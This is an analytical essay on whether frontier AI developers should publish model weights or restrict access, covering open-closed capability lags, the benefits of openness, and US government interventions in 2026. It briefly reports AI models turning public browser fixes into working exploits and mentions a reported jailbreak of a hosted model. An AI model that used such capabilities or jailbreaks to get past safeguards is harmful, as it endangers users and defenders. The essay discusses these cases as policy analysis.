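Some developers never publish the weights of their leading model and train a separate one for open release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. Epoch gives the larger version 140.8 points on its index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later as a hosted model. The open model scored about the same as o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January. The public therefore got weights about as capable as a six-month-old OpenAI product, much as it would have from a delayed release.

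An open model from Alibaba, published 11 days before gpt-oss, scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but the comparison supports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

Each approach has a safety advantage. A developer that trains a model for open release can filter its training data with publication in mind. A developer that publishes an old hosted model has months of records of how people used and abused it, though it still needs to test what fine-tuning could do.

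### Preparing before a capability spreads

An adaptation period is the time from when a dangerous capability first appears, usually in a few closed models, until anyone can use it freely. AISI calls this "preparation time" for cyber defenders. Its length is the smaller of *L* and *d*. If a developer keeps its weights private for two years but a rival publishes an equal model after six months, society has only those six months to prepare.

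Those months are useful only if people act during them. Someone has to test the closed model and tell defenders what it can do, in enough detail for them to know what to fix, and defenders then have to fix it. Companies might install updates faster, replace unmaintained software and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI for defence. To prevent fraud, banks could phone customers before sending unusually large payments. Preparing for a new biological weapon could mean developing and stockpiling vaccines, which may take years, so a lag of a few months would help much less.

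Epoch's work on Firefox, published on 29 October 2026, gives an example of what needs fixing. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it by shipping updates sooner or publishing the fix's code later.

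In the spring, Anthropic had reported a similar ability in Mythos Preview, which it announced less than five months before Z.AI published GLM-5.3. If the two tests are comparable, this ability may have spread faster than the six-to-seven-month lag for cyber skills would suggest. But an earlier closed model may have had the ability without anyone testing for it, and the true lag would then be longer.

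Tuskira estimated that a fix takes large organisations three to five months. If that is right and the lag is six or seven months, a company that started at once would have one to four months to spare, but one that waited three months might not finish in time.

Open models can help defenders as well. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that his company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. He thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That difference in speed is a good reason to give defenders time before a release, but a weaker reason never to release, since a hospital that can't get into a vetted programme may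 have no other capable model to use.

### Who publishes next

Premise (4) is that no equally capable open-weight model is available while a developer restricts its own. For cyber skills in 2026, this held for the very best models but not for those slightly behind them. In mid-October, six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Epoch still ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open model for cyber. A lag of six or seven months from its release puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos. The restrictions on Mythos had therefore kept its abilities, or at least the full range of them, out of open release for about six months. Restrictions on a closed model from February gave very little protection by then, because a criminal could download GLM-5.3 and run it without any restrictions.

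New closed models keep appearing, so restrictions can limit access to each new capability for a few months. Defenders have to prepare again for each one, and they will fall behind if every round of repairs takes longer than the lag between closed and open releases.

The lag also depends on decisions by a handful of companies. Suppose three open developers could match a closed model after 6, 9 and 14 months. If all of them publish as soon as they can, *L* is six months. If the first keeps its model private, *L* becomes nine months. The first developer can't use the measured lag to justify its own release, because that release would set the lag. It has to consider when the second developer would publish, which here is three months later.

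GLM-5.3 was in roughly that position. Z.AI published the weights in late August, and no other open model on Epoch's cyber index had matched it by mid-October. The release therefore added at least about seven weeks of exposure, unless Epoch missed an equally capable model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days after Z.AI's announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman publicly warned about open models with near-frontier cyber skills. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but the calculation supports his concern.

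If each open developer expects another to publish soon, each has a reason to go first, and the lag shrinks even though all of them might prefer a longer one. Özcan and colleagues observe that no common standard restrains them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly covers only closed models so far, according to The Next Web. It therefore applies to the American companies that reach a capability first, but not to the mostly Chinese developers that decide how soon everyone else can download it.

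## Whether restricted access delivers the benefits of openness

A developer that keeps its weights from criminals also keeps them from people who would have used them well. Premise (5) says that most of the benefits of openness survive anyway, because people can get them through a hosted model or one of the other options. Different people want different benefits:

- Scientists want to run the same model again years later and get the same results.
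- Some researchers want to study or change a model's internals.
- Speakers of small languages, and specialists in narrow fields, want to retrain the model for their own needs.
- Hospitals, governments and companies with secrets want to keep their data on their own machines, sometimes with no internet connection.
- Nearly everyone wants a low price.
- Anyone who builds work around a model wants to know that nobody can withdraw it.
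- Other companies want to sell the model or build competing products from it.
- The public benefits when anyone can examine a model without asking its developer.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that people can get much of the benefit of openness by other means. Few people want the weights for their own sake. An auditor wants to find faults, and a school wants a tutor that works. A school without powerful computers gets more from a hosted model than from a 350-gigabyte download. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report*, which covers a survey of 1,494 developers, that even companies with engineers often struggle to put open models into production.

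People who work with open weights reply that the benefit is having the weights themselves. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the adoption of open weights partly to users' control over how they use a model. Mozilla compares a subscription to renting. A subscriber may get a better model than an owner has, but the provider can raise the price or end access.

When a developer restricts one model, people can still download others. They lose only the difference between the restricted model and the best open one for their purpose, and only until an open model catches up. Carey reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of AI agents, compared with 67.9% for the best open model. A linguist who needs a stable program to sort sentences may lose nothing, while a company that wants a private agent for complicated work may lose a lot.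 Premises (4) and (5) are therefore in tension, because a closer open alternative reduces both what the public loses from the restriction and how much the restriction protects them.

### Repeating an experiment

Hosted models caused problems for scientists early on. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that many researchers were using. It then agreed to keep the model available for research. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions.

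In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often model retirement affects medical research. They used GPT-4o to find model names in 61,077 abstracts and looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models, which gave them 8,931 uses of a model in 5,242 papers. Closed commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the uses and open-weight models for 12.2%. In 41.6% of cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years.

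Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement. If researchers start work when such a model is released, finish in six months and wait another eight for publication, readers have two months to repeat the work before the model is retired. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 for retirement on 23 October 2026. Those four models account for about 44% of all the model uses in the study.

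The problem may be larger than Wolfrath and colleagues measured, because they excluded papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which is too imprecise for anyone to repeat the experiment. They also couldn't count unannounced changes to models that were still on sale. But retiring a model doesn't invalidate every result obtained with it. Another team can use a newer model to test a claim that language models can sort pathology reports, whereas a finding that one system missed 4% of tumours applies only to that version.

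*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that even open models allow complete replication only if researchers also control the software around them and record exact versions. It suggests including at least one open model as a baseline in studies of proprietary models. Readers could then repeat part of the work after the closed model is no longer available.

A developer could solve most of this without publishing anything by keeping each retired version available to researchers for ten years. Researchers would usually tolerate slow service, but the developer would have to maintain old software and reserve some computing capacity for customers who pay little.

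### What scientists choose

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model as a research tool or subject. Papers that compare several model families usually include both open and closed ones, so Dunivin looked separately at papers that used only one family. By 2026, 44.0% of those papers used an open-weight family and 44.2% used GPT models, down from 80.9% in 2023.

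Dunivin's open-weight share is much higher than Wolfrath and colleagues', but their study covered only medicine, combined several years and searched only abstracts. Dunivin relied on software to decide whether authors had used a model or just mentioned it, and the software was right about 89% of the time in tests.

Dunivin argues that these figures don't show a preference for repeatable science. Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen, made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell. After adjusting for research field, Dunivin estimated that papers from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5% respectively. If openness itself were the attraction, papers from Chinese institutions should have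 been more likely to use those models too.

Some scientists in China may have chosen open-weight models because closed developers such as Anthropic don't serve them, but Dunivin couldn't separate this from the effects of price, performance or language. The study shows that many scientists could now repeat experiments because the weights are available, but not that anyone has repeated more of them as a result.

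### Inspecting and adapting a model

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that the conclusions of an experiment often depend on facts that researchers can currently establish only for open-weight models. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a model has learned a rule of grammar. A hosted service might add hidden instructions to her prompt or send it to a different version of the model, and either could change the answer. With the weights, she controls everything the model receives. She still can't check whether it saw her test sentences in training, because most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data.

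A host could offer a researcher a plain version of the model, with a fixed version number and no added instructions. It could also let her study the internals remotely through a research API like the one Bucknall and Trager recommended, though it would have to limit measurements that could be combined to reconstruct the weights.

Adapting a model to a small language often requires changes to the model itself. Models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build mostly from widely used languages. If a sentence takes four times as many tokens in a small language as in English, it costs about four times as much to process, and the model can handle only a quarter as much text at once. Someone with the weights can add tokens for the language, train the model on local books and radio transcripts, and give the result to schools. A hosted fine-tuning service usually accepts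 training examples but doesn't let customers change the vocabulary. The adapted model also stays on the developer's servers and may become unavailable when the developer retires the original.

The community may lack the engineers or computers for that work, and even afterwards the best hosted model may handle the language better than a smaller open one. Hosting also lets the developer test an adapted model for faults. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

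People do adapt open models. Hugging Face listed more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Toh and Jain write that a substantial share of the models on public sites derive from fairly few releases. These counts don't show how many of the derivatives serve small languages or how well they work.

### What open models are worth

In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open weights, so they had to reason by analogy with open-source software. A few months later, Nagle and Yue published an estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They matched benchmark scores with prices and traffic from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a model router that handles just under 1% of the market.

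Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

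Nagle and Yue then looked each week for closed models that had an open alternative with both a higher score and a lower price. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. If customers had always switched to the better open model, they would have spent about 70.6% less. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion in 2025, that gives:

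0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

This is money that customers could have saved but didn't, so it doesn't measure what they would lose if open models disappeared. Nagle and Yue also calculated that users of open models would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year if they had to switch to the cheapest closed models of at least equal performance. This smaller estimate is more relevant to premise (5), but it is probably too low. It assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors, and it leaves out fine-tuning, local use and ideas that spread from one developer to another.

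Customers may also have good reasons to pay more. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, legal recourse against an established supplier and qualities that benchmarks miss, but they couldn't tell which mattered most. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive improvements in the leading closed models don't show up on public benchmarks.

Newer data from another router support this view. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), customers of its gateway can change models by editing one line. In July, three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Anthropic still collected 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. Since these customers switch so readily, probably many were paying for quality and part of the $24.8 billion was never available to save. But Vercel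 sells the gateway, and its customers may switch more than most.

Open models' share has also grown quickly. The table combines these two sources with figures from Mozilla's report, as cited by Business Standard (2026), and from the investor Tunguz.

| Router and period | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
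| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Nearly a third | Not given | Business Standard |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69%, among models it names | Not given | Tunguz |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |

Token counts exaggerate the importance of open models, because people give cheap models the work that uses the most tokens. Vercel's open-weight figures also cover only four Chinese companies that serve their own models. Customers can use these models without holding the weights, so the growth in Vercel's figures is better evidence of demand for cheap hosted models than of demand for the weights themselves.

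According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's has fallen from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens over the past three years. Mozilla credits much of the fall to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which pressured other developers to lower their prices. If that is right, people who have never used an open model have benefited too. But better chips and software would have lowered prices anyway. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, open models owe part of their low cost to work that closed developers paid for.

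A closed model can also be cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs about a sixth of the average price on Vercel's gateway, though DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs only a sixteenth. Customers who think DeepSeek charges too much can look for another host or run the model themselves, while OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI to keep the price down.

### Data that cannot leave the building

A hospital that sends a patient's notes to a hosted model gives them to another company, which might keep them, lose them to a hacker or have to hand them to a foreign court. A government may do secret work on computers that never connect to the internet. A company with an unreleased design may not want an AI developer to see it, especially one that might enter the same business. All three can avoid these problems by running a downloaded model on their own machines.

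Some companies avoid open models because they think using one makes their data public. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes Nagle's reply: "Your data's never leaving your servers." Nagle is referring to models that a company runs itself. If a company uses an open model on DeepSeek's servers, DeepSeek receives the data.

Much of this work doesn't need the best model available. Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which open-weight models were competitive with closed ones at summarising medical evidence, making clinical decisions and extracting findings from radiology reports. A hospital that wants a model for one of these tasks may lose little when a developer keeps its newest model private.

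Private hosting provides some of the benefits of running open weights on one's own computers. A host can promise not to store requests, but customers have to trust it, and the data still pass through its machines. A secure enclave might satisfy a hospital that mainly needs to control who sees its records. It would help less on a computer with no internet connection, because the customer needs a key from the developer. The developer could issue a key that lasts a year, but then it couldn't stop misuse on that computer until the key expired.

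Hiding requests from the host also weakens the monitoring that makes hosting safer. Running a model locally has risks for the customer too, since a small clinic with no security staff may protect its records worse than a large host would. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that nobody can measure local use centrally, so it isn't clear how many hospitals and governments run models this way.

### Depending on someone else's model

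In June 2026, US export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks. Vercel reported that daily use on its gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July, but nine in ten of the teams then using the model hadn't used it before. Most of the earlier customers had apparently switched to something else and not returned. The episode shows that a hosted model can become unavailable for reasons its developer doesn't control, and that customers with good alternatives can cope.

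Switching models is harder for a company that has built its software around one model and refined its prompts over months. Nagle told Eastwood that such companies might save money in the long run by switching but would lose money at first. With downloaded weights, they could at least choose when to switch. The model would keep working, though export controls might make it illegal for some of them to keep using it.

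Restricted access allows some competition. Thousands of companies build products on hosted models, but they can't sell the model itself or, in most cases, train a competing one on its answers. Adding more hosts doesn't necessarily lead to price competition. OpenRouter had five listings for Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, all at the same price, which Nagle and Yue take as a sign that Anthropic set it. Interconnects predicts that a few companies will dominate the most advanced models, as they do cloud computing, while a larger open-model economy will spread its revenue among many more firms.

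Restricted access also preserves some of the wide scrutiny that openness allows. Anyone with an account can look for faults in a hosted model's answers, though only published weights let outsiders study the model's internals without the developer's approval. But Toh and Jain point out that tests of an original model don't carry over to modified versions. A hospital could therefore use an altered copy of an open model that nobody has tested, even if thousands of people have examined the original.

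### What each option keeps

The table compares each option with publishing the same model's weights at launch. "Enclave" means encrypted weights on hardware that the developer can refuse to unlock, and the marks for delayed release apply after the weights are published.

| Benefit | Hosted | Tiered | Research access | Enclave | Gated | Delayed | Main reason for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
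| Repeatable experiments | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept | Kept | The developer can change or retire the model |
| Study of internals | Lost | Lost | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept | Kept | Detailed measurements can reveal the weights |
| Small languages and special fields | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept | Hosts limit retraining; gated licences may limit who can use the result |
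| Private and offline use | Partly kept | Partly kept | Lost | Partly kept | Kept | Kept | Requests go to the developer, or the customer needs its key |
| Low price | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept | One company sets the price or limits commercial use |
| Independence from a supplier | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Partly kept | Kept | The developer can end access, or at least the licence |
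| Competition | Partly kept | Partly kept | Lost | Partly kept | Lost | Partly kept | Terms forbid rival uses; delayed weights may be out of date |
| Wide scrutiny | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | The developer chooses who looks closely, or the weights arrive late |

Developers could reverse many of these losses without publishing any weights, by changing their prices and terms. They could keep retired models running for researchers, announce every change, allow more fine-tuning, store less data and let customers build competing products. These changes would reduce their revenue and, in some cases, their ability to detect misuse.

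Other losses come from technical limits and may shrink as tools improve. Researchers might become able to measure a model's internals without being able to reconstruct the model, and software inside an enclave might detect abuse without showing anyone the requests. Nobody has yet shown that either works well enough on a leading closed model for developers to offer it today.

Scientists who use a model depend on whoever holds its weights. A developer can promise ten years of access, but it may go bankrupt, its government may order it to end access, or it may let the promise lapse, as xAI did with its date for Grok 3. A developer could deposit its weights with a university consortium that would keep the model running if the company withdrew it. Scientists would then depend on an institution with less reason to refuse them, but the consortium would still have to decide whom to admit, and thieves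 could target a second copy of the weights.

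## Who decides who gets access

A consortium that kept retired models running would have to choose its users, as every other host does. Premise (6) requires that outsiders be able to hold accountable whoever makes these choices. Shevlane acknowledges the worry that his own proposal "centralizes power in the hands of AI developers", who have a commercial interest in selling access and may not have to explain their decisions. Applicants who are refused cannot tell whether the developer fears misuse, dislikes a critic or wants to hold back a competitor. Three of the first partners in Project Glasswing also sold Anthropic's models, and companies outside the project could not find out whether that had influenced the choice of partners.

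### A freedom without a say

Shevlane first replies that publishing weights doesn't distribute the power people are worried about. He borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, between a freedom to act as one likes and a power over how others act. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to run it for her own purposes, but no power over what a criminal does with the same file. Shevlane therefore says that "democratising" AI can mean either that many people can use it or that users collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Open release achieves the first but undermines the second, because no common rule can bind people who each have a copy.

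Shevlane is right about this, but the freedom that open weights give users is worth more than he allows. Nobody can refuse access to a person who already has the weights, whereas a customer of a hosted model can lose her access and has no say over how others use the model. A good open model also limits a closed developer's power, because people the developer turns down can use the open model instead. Shevlane accepts that sharing out the developer's power requires putting structured access under wider governance, so his reply works only if a government or an independent body actually sets the rules.

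His second reply is that wide availability often favours people who are already powerful. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but the police still make the arrests because the law allows them to. Likewise, an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on her boss. People with legal authority, data and money may gain the most from a tool that everyone can have.

Whether open release mainly benefits the rich and powerful depends on the tool. Surveillance software fits that pattern well, but a free tutor probably helps a poor family more than a rich one. Even where open release is unequal, restricted access can be more so. Project Glasswing, for example, began with some of the world's largest companies, while small organisations had to wait.

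Shevlane also suggests that developers could use structured access against the powerful, for example by refusing governments that want AI for political repression. A developer could find it hard to refuse its own government, which is also a large customer and can regulate the company. In a recent dispute over a different use of AI, Anthropic raised ethical and safety concerns about AI in war, and the Pentagon then designated the company a national security risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

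### Washington intervenes

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of cyber ability.

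An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it in May because he worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report. The final order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

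Ten days later the government used export controls. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

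Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, to make sure it complied. An email address and a payment card don't establish nationality, so Anthropic probably had no quick way to separate its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls that establish nationality.

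On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its letter didn't mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, to about 20 customers. Altman said the company had planned an open launch and had limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI described the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which on its own would leave the choice with OpenAI, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved them one by one.

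The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Sol was approved about a week later, after CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July.

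### The reasons, and the experts who rejected them

The directive cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no leading developer could release anything.

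This is the account of a company defending its product, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. But outside experts were also unconvinced. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he isn't disinterested, but the Los Angeles Times reports that a broad group of specialists criticised the government's actions.

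Officials had some reason to take a report of a jailbreak seriously. In April, Anthropic had told them that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later said that Amodei had in effect come to Washington and announced a "cyber weapon". After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a phrase that could cover far more than resistance to jailbreaks.

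Both companies objected mainly to the procedure. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI said government control of access shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI complied with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release.

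OpenAI consented two weeks after the government forced a rival's models offline. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is therefore voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank that often opposes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Axios called the pattern of one-off interventions a "shadow AI policy" in its *AI+ Government* newsletter.

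Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warns of "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Neither offers evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, though outsiders couldn't easily tell if they had.

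### A review that nobody outside can read

The Trump administration had finished its framework for testing AI models by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this wouldn't describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to see it.

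CAISI, the agency that tested Sol, has also become harder to scrutinise. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had begun to oversee its staff informally. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. But the public can't judge a decision when both the standard and the test results are secret.

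Shevlane's first reply to the concern about concentrated power was that governments or independent civil society bodies could set standards for which capabilities developers make available, in what form and to whom. This remedy is still mostly a proposal. The US government has decided these questions for particular models but has not published a standard. Civil society groups have produced advice and evaluations, but none has the authority to decide.

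Congress could still provide a clearer process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order didn't define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that the agency could extend by 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill was still in committee in mid-November, and the existing review remained voluntary.

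### Users in other countries

Before the June directive, some foreign institutions had good access to the restricted models. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. With the directive ten days later, the US government showed that it could end all such arrangements in an evening.

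Suppose a Dutch bank had joined the project and was halfway through repairing its payment software on 12 June. It would have lost access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, with no political say in the country that made the decision. The Foundation for American Innovation described Sol's first customers as a small set of US companies. If that is right, the bank would have waited 13 days longer for Sol than an American competitor on the list. That delay is short, but the bank would now have to plan for a longer one.

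Later previews have included some foreign users. Google, for example, first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of governments and trusted partners. But Conner notes that it isn't clear whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early tests, which would leave one fewer public body able to check a developer's claims.

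This uncertainty strengthens the case for open or national models. A bank that had downloaded a model's weights could have kept running its copy through June. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats the US review as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on a foreign power. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

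Open weights are an imperfect answer. In October the most capable open model for cyber work was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which was about six months behind the closed frontier and equally available to the bank's attackers. Countries can also support their own developers, as Switzerland has with Apertus, but few can afford to match the leading American companies. Most governments must realistically choose between a better model that another country can cut off and a weaker one that it can't. A hospital with routine work may sensibly choose the weaker model, but the choice is much harder for a bank facing attackers with the best tools.

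### Who gets to defend themselves

When OpenAI expanded its cyber programme in April, it said it didn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". But by August it was reviewing organisations' applications for Daybreak Red, and in November it began to require separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI defends its decisions by saying that it relies on objective criteria, such as verified identity, that it can increasingly automate. This reasonably describes Daybreak Blue, the tier that unlocks least, because a reviewer who only confirms that a passport is genuine has little room to favour a friend. But Red also depends on an organisation's capabilities and plans, which take judgement to assess. OpenAI also chose the criteria itself, and it decides what each tier unlocks.

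OpenAI has since argued that companies shouldn't have the final say. In a June policy paper described in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI said that democratic governments should make decisions about AI safety and called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder also suspects a business motive, since large companies could more easily afford compulsory reviews, which could shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market. OpenAI can consistently support a binding public test and object to an improvised customer list, but it would benefit from both positions.

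### What companies have to provide

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't appear to settle who decides on access. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves, not which customers they must accept or how a rejected applicant could appeal.

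European law gives evaluators more access to AI models than it gives customers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give outside evaluators access. Neither the Act nor the code gives a bank or a hospital the right to use a restricted model. Competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to supply a rival, but the conditions are strict and cases can take years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

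### Four ways to decide

A developer, a government or an independent body could decide who gets access. Any of them could also bind itself to published criteria and let applicants appeal.

| Who or what decides | Expertise | Accountability | Speed | Risk of favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees how people misuse it | Weak; refused applicants have little recourse | Hours or days | High, towards partners and against competitors |
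| National government | Has secret intelligence about attackers, but may lack technical staff | Strong if it publishes reasons and courts can review them; weak otherwise | Weeks, as in June 2026 | High if officials have political friends or enemies; foreigners may come last |
| Independent body | Can hire specialists, but needs the developer's data | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Probably weeks at first | Lower, though industry may gain influence over it |
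| Published criteria with appeal | Good for facts such as identity, poor for judging intent | Strong, because applicants can compare a decision with the rule | Fast for simple cases, slower on appeal | Low in each case, but the criteria themselves may be biased |

The speed of access decisions matters because defenders lose time while officials deliberate. If rivals will publish an equally capable open model six months after a closed model is ready, a 30-day review before any partner can use the closed model takes up about a sixth of the defenders' head start. Officials could avoid most of that loss by letting a few partners start work during the review.

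Published criteria are the best choice for the lower tiers, where a mistaken approval does limited harm. They work less well for the top tiers, because an attacker who knows the criteria can set up a company that meets them. Those decisions need judgement, and an independent body would have less reason to abuse that discretion than a developer or a politician would. Toh and Jain's publicly administered tiers would rely on such a body. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence to replace trust in institutions, which would make any of these decision-makers easier to check.

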